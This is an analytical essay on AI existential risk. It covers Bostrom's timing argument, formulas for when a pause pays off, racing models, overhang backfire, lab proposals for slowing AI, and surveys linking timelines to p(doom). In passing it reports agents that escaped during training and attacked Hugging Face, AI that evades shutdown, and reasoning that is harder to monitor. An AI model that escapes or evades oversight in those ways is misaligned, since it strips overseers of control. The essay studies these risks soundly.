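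The commenter cousin_it pointed out that Bostrom's comparison leaves out fates worse than death. If a few powerful people align AI to themselves, everyone else might end up in servitude they can't escape. If a year of servitude is as bad as a normal year is good, and servitude would last as long as the good life Bostrom imagines, a 30% chance of it would cut the acceptable risk of extinction from 97% to about 37%. Another participant doubted that anybody would want human servants once machines did everything better, though he conceded that this wouldn't stop sadists. The chance of servitude is a forecast, but how many good years would make up for a bad one is a moral question.

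Another reader noticed that the same argument supports cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If revival would also bring 1,400 years of life, each percentage point of confidence that cryonics works lowers Bostrom's cutoff by one point. Someone who thinks it has a 20% chance of working should refuse any AI risk above 77%. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make it better to wait longer, but noted that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. This objection is factual, so it should also persuade people who accept Bostrom's moral starting point.

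Häggström's main complaint is about consent. He thinks building superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The average person, he writes, would probably find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom had told Kulveit that it's possible to study which choice serves people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but if people have a right to refuse a gamble with their lives, showing that the gamble is good for them doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on them.

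### When do forecasts and moral views belong together?

Forecasts and basic moral views have no logical bearing on each other. Learning that AGI will arrive in 2030, for example, is no reason to think that future people matter less. Even if a survey found that people who care about future generations also gave higher probabilities of extinction, neither belief would justify the other.

Concern for future generations can still reasonably go with a high estimate of extinction risk. People who have this concern have more reason to study extinction, so they may know evidence that others haven't seen. That can justify a higher estimate, unless they read only people who share their fears. Some correlations come from wording, as when people who value human control report a higher risk of catastrophe because they count more outcomes as catastrophes. A forecast can also determine whether a moral view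 has practical consequences. Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now should care a great deal about Bostrom's question if AGI could arrive in 2035, but hardly at all if it can't arrive before 2150, when almost everyone alive now will be dead.

It is a mistake to let values change a forecast. The loss of billions of future lives makes a 2% risk more important, but it doesn't make it a 20% risk, and hoping for 1,400 years of youth is no reason to think alignment is easy. One way to catch this is to ask whether your probability would change if you held the opposite moral view, and to be suspicious if it would. Bostrom seems to pass this test. Häggström, who finds AI accelerationism abhorrent, grants that Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction, even though he argues for an earlier launch.

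## What does a given probability of catastrophe imply for policy?

Two people can share a moral view and a 20% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and still disagree about what to do. Suppose one thinks the risk is 20% no matter what anyone does. The other thinks it is 5% if developers are careful and 35% if they race, and thinks care and racing are equally likely. Only the second person has a reason to support a policy that makes developers more careful.

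In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on how people build it. Choosing between policies requires knowing how the risk would differ between them, and a single p(doom) figure doesn't include that.

### When is a pause better than building now?

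Let n be the risk of catastrophe if developers build now, s the risk after a pause that holds, and r the risk if the pause fails and a less careful rival takes the lead. If h is the chance that the pause holds, the risk from pausing is h × s + (1 − h) × r. For someone who only wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe, pausing is better when:

h > (r − n) ÷ (r − s)

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% from building now (n), 6% if a pause holds (s) and 20% if it fails (r), the pause needs a better than 71% chance of holding to reduce the risk. That threshold stays the same if all three risks are 40 points higher. Someone who puts the risk of building now at 50% rather than 10% should therefore require the same confidence that the pause will hold, if they agree on the differences between the three risks.

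| Build now (n) | Pause holds (s) | Pause fails (r) | Chance of holding that a pause needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 46% | 60% | 71% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 56% |
| 10% | 6% | 12% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | No chance is high enough |

The level does matter near the extremes, because it limits how much a pause can change the risk. If someone puts n at 99%, a failed pause can raise the risk by at most one point. If a successful pause would cut the risk to 90%, they should favour a pause with more than a 10% chance of holding. Yudkowsky and Soares are roughly in this position. They argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international ban, which they can consistently support without being confident that it would hold. For someone who puts n at 1%, a successful pause can lower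 the risk by at most one point, so if a failed pause would raise it to 5%, they need at least 80% confidence that the pause will hold.

The formula counts only catastrophe. It omits, for example, the deaths of people waiting for better medicine, which Bostrom's timing results include. If someone considers the delay as bad as two extra percentage points of risk, the 71% in the first row becomes 86%. If they consider it as bad as four points, even a pause that is certain to hold isn't worth having.

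### What would people do with the time?

A pause reduces the risk only if safety improves while it lasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that pausing made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In the formula's terms, he thought s was about equal to n, so a pause would not have been justified however likely it was to hold.

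Amodei now thinks that current models are a "gold mine" of evidence about what goes wrong, and that one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he would use the time to run companies' systems more carefully, improve alignment, learn to see inside models, and test them better. He also wanted to slow down because AI progress has been faster since the summer and because of the Hugging Face attack. But his view of how to use the time could have changed his policy even if his estimate of n had stayed the same.

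### Would a pause hold?

Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the top American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six months to a year. A company can therefore pause alone for weeks, perhaps months, before it loses its lead, but a pause of several years would need an agreement.

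The governments that would have to make the agreement have shown little interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China. He has good strategic reasons for this condition, but it gives China less reason to agree. He also worries that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement.

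A longer pause leaves time for more safety work but is more likely to collapse. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, so it has a 77% chance of lasting five years and a 36% chance of lasting 20. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause and 20% if a pause collapses. If five years of research would cut the risk to 6%, a five-year pause needs a 71% chance of holding to reduce the overall risk, so it is worth trying. If 20 years would cut the risk to 1%, a 20-year pause needs only a 53% chance of holding, but its 36% chance falls well short. This calculation understates the case for the longer pause, because research done before a collapse would still be useful afterwards and would bring the risk after a collapse below 20%.

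The broadest call for a ban is an open-ended one, published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. The letter had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Meeting these conditions would make s very low, but nobody knows how long that would take. The signatories therefore need to believe that a ban could last, or that building now is so dangerous that a failed ban would add little risk.

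### How a pause could backfire

The third belief a pause needs is that it won't leave a large compute overhang, or another kind of overhang, that speeds up the takeoff afterwards. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* works through one way this could happen. In the model, AI's capability depends on three things:

- how much money a developer spends on a training run;
- how much computing power each dollar buys;
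- how much capability the algorithms get out of that computing power.

There is limited room left for better algorithms, more spending and better chips, and an explosive takeoff starts when total progress across the three reaches a fixed level. If a pause holds back algorithms, AI reaches that level later through more spending and better chips, and more algorithmic improvements remain to be made when takeoff starts. AI systems working as researchers can make those improvements fastest, because they don't have to wait for new supercomputers. A developer that trained its model on a larger supercomputer can also run more copies of it as researchers.

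The post tested this by making investment grow three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum takeoff speed rose from 24 to 52 factors of ten in effective computing per year. In a version without the extra copies of AI researchers, it rose only from 25.5 to 28, so most of the effect came from those copies. The post describes these numbers as much more illustrative than predictive.

The simulations varied investment but did not include a pause. The post argues that a pause would have a similar effect if it mostly slowed work on algorithms, but many proposals would limit large training runs instead. In this model, that should have the opposite effect. Developers who couldn't spend more would need better algorithms to reach takeoff, so they would have fewer quick improvements left and would run fewer copies. The model therefore gives a reason to oppose pauses that mostly slow work on algorithms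 and to favor limits on large training runs, at least while those limits last.

One reader objected that the model treats the store of unused investment as constant, although it doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips, and so understates the benefits of spending more now. The same objection weakens the case for limiting training runs, because a four-year limit would let the store grow fourfold unless the agreement also covered chip production.

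The post also notes that developers will probably find ways to make AI use more computing power on each problem, so they could run fewer copies than its model assumes. It adds that the model leaves out the safety research lost when takeoff starts earlier. Raising investment in Davidson's takeoff model also sped up takeoff, but the post doesn't treat this as enough to show that its simpler model is correct.

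The model measures only the speed of takeoff, so it can't show whether a pause is worthwhile overall. If safety research during a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 6%, and a faster takeoff would add two points, s would be 8% and the pause would need an 83% chance of holding. If the faster takeoff added four points or more, the pause would not reduce the risk even if it held.

### When does racing reduce the risk?

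Some people want a careful company to stay ahead because they think somebody else will build AGI anyway. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company builds it first and 20% if its rival does, and the company has a 50% chance of winning the race. The risk is then 15% if the company races and 20% if it drops out. But if the rival's risk is only 12%, racing lowers the risk by just one percentage point. A race can also make both companies less careful, and if that adds more risk than racing removes, the company should drop out.

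*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much less careful teams become when they race to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

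Suppose there are T teams and none of them knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth safety × e more to it than letting another team win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in T where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

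safety × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ T

chance of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × T)

If µ is at least e × T, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. The table compares the chance of disaster when µ is 1 with the chance when every team knows every other team's capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
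| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

When capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. For example, a team with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a 40% chance of a successful AI. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the second team, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

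In this model, AI becomes safer in proportion to the size of the lead, up to the maximum. But the model gives no reason to enter a race, because every team has the same aims and would be equally careful in the same position. An extra team raises the risk in both columns. Someone who favours racing has to add the assumptions that the rivals are clearly worse and that the leader will use its lead for safety, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. The benefit depends on how much worse the rivals are.

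Amodei denies that his strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He calls it a "race to the top", in which good practices help a company recruit staff and its competitors copy them. He concedes that this works better for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate", so encouraging others to race towards both superintelligence and those standards is a bad bargain. He also points out that Amodei admits the strategy works to some extent from second place.

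### When is it safe to learn from mistakes?

Companies can also use iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in stages and fixing the faults that appear. This works if faults appear before they can do irreversible harm. Suppose each of ten generations of AI has a 20% chance of bringing a new fault that could cause a catastrophe. If developers catch 95% of these faults in time, the total risk is about 10%. If they catch 80%, it is about a third. Under these assumptions, someone who is optimistic about iterative deployment must expect developers to catch nearly every dangerous fault, and to keep doing so as models become more capable.

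The faults of 2026 did limited harm, but Amodei thinks the harm won't stay limited if a later system is as badly aligned as the agents that attacked Hugging Face and more capable. In September he worried that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the incidents a "warning shot" and concluded that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The incidents give some support to both sides, since the companies found the faults, but only after the agents had broken into other people's systems.

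Developers may also find it harder to catch faults by reading models' written reasoning, as OpenAI president Greg Brockman acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, doubted that research would slow but said companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing. Developers would also lose what they learn from public use of a model, which is much of the point of iterative deployment.

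### Different plans for slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI down. The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, though all would do better if they all cooperated.

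The signatories did not call for a pause, and The Decoder noted that they disagree among themselves. The pause formula shows how they could still sign the same text. Someone who thinks a pause needs a 71% chance of holding to be worthwhile, and puts that chance at 50% today, should oppose a pause now. But the same person should want better tools for checking compliance if they would raise the chance to 80%.

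Altman's view has changed the most. In 2023 he thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was safest. After the Hugging Face attack he said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In an essay of 30 November 2026, he and Brockman proposed a limit on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, and said the limit could rise as safety techniques improve. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. This is a reason for a limit even if the risk of misalignment is zero. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future, but they also consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

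Pachocki had proposed a shared capability ceiling a week earlier, to last until developers can monitor models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that companies use different data, and that a company can make a model more capable after pretraining without changing the score. A company could therefore stay under a ceiling measured by perplexity while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI also plans to publish its perplexity figures over time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more information about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, so publishing the figures is safer if companies have already agreed on a limit.

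Amodei's main proposal is a delay after each new model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can work on its successor, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. Safety work is exempt. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic needed several weeks to repair serious faults, so 14 days is probably too short to fix a fault, though it may be enough to notice one. Waiting 60 to 90 days would allow about one round of repairs.

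| Who | What they want | What would most weaken their case |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2025 letter | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | A rival that can secretly evade the ban |
| Amodei | A slower pace, with a wait before each model helps to build the next | Safety research that makes little use of the extra time |
| Altman and Pachocki | A capability limit that rises as safety improves | No reliable way to compare models |
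| Musk | Continued research, with some capabilities kept from the public | Serious harm from models that nobody has released |

Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz is less optimistic that anyone can, but he supports several of the same measures, including federal rules that let states go further, companies' continued liability for harm, and three bills on chips.

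## How much of the observed clustering do the links explain?

When Heninger wrote his essay, he had only a vague impression that people's beliefs about AI risk are correlated. Surveys have since measured some of the correlations, and most are weak. It is harder to explain why some people put the chance of catastrophe near zero and others near certainty.

### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academic researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

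Field found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together. The "controllable tool" beliefs are that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" beliefs are that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, but the analysis grouped statements rather than people. For example, agreeing that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about had a correlation of 0.33 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. If answers are normally distributed, about 61% of people would be on the same side of the median on both questions, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. The other 39% would be above the median on one question and below it on the other.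 Opinions on the minimum wage and policing were more closely correlated in Joshi's survey.

Some of the 0.33 correlation comes from wording, because "too far away to be worth worrying about" is already partly a judgement about risk. Some also comes from recruitment. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and they disagreed with both statements much more than everyone else did. Including them would produce a correlation of about 0.1 even if everyone else's answers to the two statements were unrelated.

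Field's survey can't show whether people who expect AGI soon also expect disaster, because its "timelines" are the dates when people want AGI. The dates people wanted were almost unrelated to whether they thought AGI was far away (correlation 0.09).

### Timelines and risk in the same people

Heninger checked forecasts. He took three pairs of answers from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers:

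- the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of existing, and the chance that technology will advance ten times faster within two years of its arrival;
- the chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and the chance of vastly smarter AI within two years of human-level AI;
- the chance of human-level AI within ten years, and the chance that people lose control of it and go extinct.

None of the pairs looked correlated to him, though he gave no coefficients. He didn't know whether the respondents had several detailed models or not even a simple one. The first two pairs concern timelines and takeoff, where the links can run in either direction, so the lack of a pattern is unsurprising. The third pair should be correlated, but a weak correlation is hard to see by eye.

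The check is worth repeating on AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 2,778 researchers answered almost the same questions. If 350 of them answered both questions in a pair, a true correlation of 0.15 would show up as statistically significant about four times in five.

The best figures come from a February 2026 survey of 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, who gave their median date for AGI and their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median date was 2033 and the median risk was 25%. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so people who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates, but timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

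To compare the correlation of 0.25 with what the links warrant, we can convert it into a slope. Half the respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years, and the standard deviation of their risk estimates was 24 points. Each year earlier therefore went with about 1.5 points more risk. In the earlier table from Lifland's 2022 thread, the conditional forecasts of the four more worried people imply between 0.7 and two points a year around the same dates. So the slope at the summit was about as steep as the links justify. The comparison is rough because a sample of 59 people is consistent with anything from no correlation to one of about 0.5 in the same direction.

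The link may also be stronger in the wider population than at the summit. People who expect AGI late are unlikely to work on existential risk from AI unless they think AGI is very dangerous, so those who expect it late and aren't worried mostly don't attend.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI dates, and in May and June it asked about catastrophe. Its summaries report each group's answers but don't match individuals' timelines with their risk estimates. Matching them would give a larger and less worried sample than the summit's.

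### From 5% to 90%

Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of early AGI at 10%, while another puts both at 90%. If they agreed on how much early AGI raises the risk of catastrophe, their 80-point difference on timelines would explain only 12 points of their 85-point difference on catastrophe using Lifland's 2022 figures, or 32 points using Kokotajlo's.

Early arrival would have to add an impossible 106 points (85 ÷ 0.8) to the chance of catastrophe to explain the whole gap. Even if the two people were certain of opposite dates, it would have to add 85 points, so both would have to believe that catastrophe has a 90% chance if AGI comes early and a 5% chance if it comes late.

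In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues examined a real gap of this kind. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to debate and forecast for eight weeks. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work would exist by 2100.

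Participants also estimated the risk of catastrophe if various events happened, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk their answers implied if the events did not happen. The table shows the median answers for five of the events. All but the growth question had a 2030 deadline.

| Event | Worried group: risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
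|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year before 2070 | 26% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AI kills people in two incidents, the second worse than the first | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

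The worried group gave explosive growth a 43% chance, and the sceptics gave it 2%. But if the worried group adopted the sceptics' 2%, its risk estimate would fall only from about 22% to 20%, and if the sceptics adopted the worried group's 43%, theirs would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. The gap between the groups' risk estimates is more than 15 points in every row, whether or not the event happens, unless experts accept a solution to alignment, which both groups gave only a 5% chance.

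If a typical pair of opponents learned whether evaluators had found the dangerous abilities in the second row, the gap between them would be expected to narrow from 22.7 points to about 21.5. This was one of the participants' best questions.

The groups differ mainly in their conditional probabilities, and they disagree even on the direction of some links. Deadly AI incidents would make the sceptics more worried and the worried group less worried, perhaps because the worried group expects such incidents to prompt a response. These answers are rough, though. When participants spent only ten minutes on a differently worded version of the question, the worried group's risk estimate rose from 23% to 37% conditional on the incidents happening.

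A different timeline, for when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, might explain much more. The worried group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a range of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes include a collapse in human wellbeing, so we can't compare the figures directly with the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. But the answers suggest that the sceptics expect powerful AI to remain manageable for centuries. That disagreement is closer to one about takeoff than one about when AGI arrives.

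### Reasonable explanations for the rest

Several modest disagreements can combine into a large one. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. One person gives each of them a 98% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each 61%. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 89% and 5%.

This explains the size of the gap, but only for people who lean the same way on all six steps. If half of people gave each step 98% and half gave it 61%, and their answers to different steps were unrelated, only one person in 64 would end up at 89% and one in 64 at 5%. More than three-quarters would end up between 13% and 34%. So if weak links are the whole explanation, most people surveyed should be in the middle and few at the extremes. At the summit, the most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more. That is more than this example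 predicts, though the summit attracted worried people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 study, says it doesn't know how the events it asked about are correlated, or how participants would react if several happened together.

If shared evidence explains the clustering, beliefs should be less correlated among people who know the same material. Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew it well were somewhat less likely to think AGI was too far away to worry about (correlation −0.14) or that the risks were overstated (−0.23). If this knowledge alone connected the two opinions, their correlation would be about 0.03 (0.14 × 0.23), far below the observed 0.33. But familiarity with one term is a crude measure of what someone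 has read.

Shared evidence doesn't seem to bring people's views together quickly. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. In the 2023 study, the typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and could summarise the worried group's arguments well, but still didn't find them persuasive.

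Both groups said they would change their minds if people like them did. The worried group's estimate would be 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, and 32% if the researchers didn't. That news wouldn't change the sceptics' estimate. Theirs would be 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and 0.02% otherwise. This is a reasonable way to learn from people with good judgement, and it would produce clustering on every question where the trusted people have a view.

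Two beliefs that rest on a shared assumption, by contrast, should be correlated in the whole sample but nearly unrelated among people who agree on that assumption. Whether future AIs will have goals of their own is a good candidate. It affects both whether they will resist being switched off and whether they could cause a catastrophe, so it could explain much of the correlation within Field's "tool" set. We could test this by checking whether, among people who think AIs will have no goals, those who trust the off switch are still more likely to call the risks overstated.

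The two groups in the 2023 study differed in assumptions that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. Either starting point would change many conditional probabilities at once, which is why almost no single piece of news closes the gap. Mood, group loyalty and copying could also produce some of these patterns.

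### Where the links fall short

The table compares the clustering that people have measured or reported with the strongest link found for each pair.

| Beliefs | Evidence that they go together | Link | Is the link enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI comes early; catastrophe is likely | Correlation of 0.25 at the 2026 summit | About 0.7 to 2 points of risk per year | Yes |
| AGI comes early; takeoff is fast | None visible in Heninger's check | Can run either way | There is no clustering to explain |
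| AIs will lack goals; people can switch them off | Positive correlation in Field's survey | Close to entailment | Yes |
| AGI comes early; alignment is intrinsically hard | Impressions only | A few points either way for most people | No |
| AGI comes early; governments are incompetent | Impressions only | An early date lowers readiness, not competence | No |
| AGI comes early; warning shots will change nothing | Korzekwa's experience | None found | No |

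In the last three rows, any strong clustering goes beyond what the links justify. Nobody has yet measured how strong the clustering is. Some of it may disappear when the questions are precise. Someone who says that "governments won't cope" may mean only that they won't have time, which follows from an early date.

### A survey that would settle it

Heninger suggested surveying AI safety researchers on many questions that have no obvious connection. To find out how much correlation is warranted, the survey would also need conditional forecasts from the same people. For early AGI and catastrophe, for example, each person would give four probabilities: early AGI, catastrophe if AGI comes early, catastrophe if it doesn't, and catastrophe overall. The first three determine the fourth, so collecting all four would also show whether each person's forecasts are consistent. The 2023 study didn't include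 a direct question about the risk if an event didn't happen.

The wording matters because, as Rosenberg and colleagues noticed, people could answer a conditional question in two ways. They could estimate what an event would cause or what they would infer from learning that it had happened. For example, a new safety law might reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had become alarming. The test needs the second kind of estimate, so the survey should ask, "If you learned that this had happened, what would you expect?" The conditions should also cover every possibility. One critic argued that the slow-progress scenario in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is faster than many forecasters expect. If so, people who expect slower progress have no scenario that matches their view.

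Some questions should have no plausible link to AGI's arrival date, such as whether governments would handle a disaster well if they had 20 years to prepare. Others should come from different fields, since Heninger also wondered whether people who are gloomy about one subject are gloomy about others. Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament are weak evidence that they are. The experts gave higher chances than superforecasters did to extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats as well as from AI, though the gap was much larger for AI. But superforecasters may rely more on how rarely such disasters have happened, which would lower all their estimates even if they were no less gloomy than the experts.

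The sample should include people who doubt that AI is dangerous, recruited the same way as those who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would be a good place to start because it follows the same people over time. In the spring of 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's effect on society that they had also answered nine months earlier. If the institute asked the same people about timelines and risk twice, it could check whether those who move their AGI date earlier raise their risk estimate by as much as their own conditional forecasts imply.

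Suppose the survey found that for every ten points higher people put the probability of early AGI, they put the probability of government incompetence six points higher. If their own conditional forecasts gave government incompetence the same probability whether or not AGI came early, the whole slope of 0.6 would be excess. If the slope disappeared among people who agreed about how institutions work, a shared assumption would be a good explanation. If it remained, and the same people also gave high probabilities to pandemics and nuclear war, Heninger's general factor would be the most likely remaining explanation.
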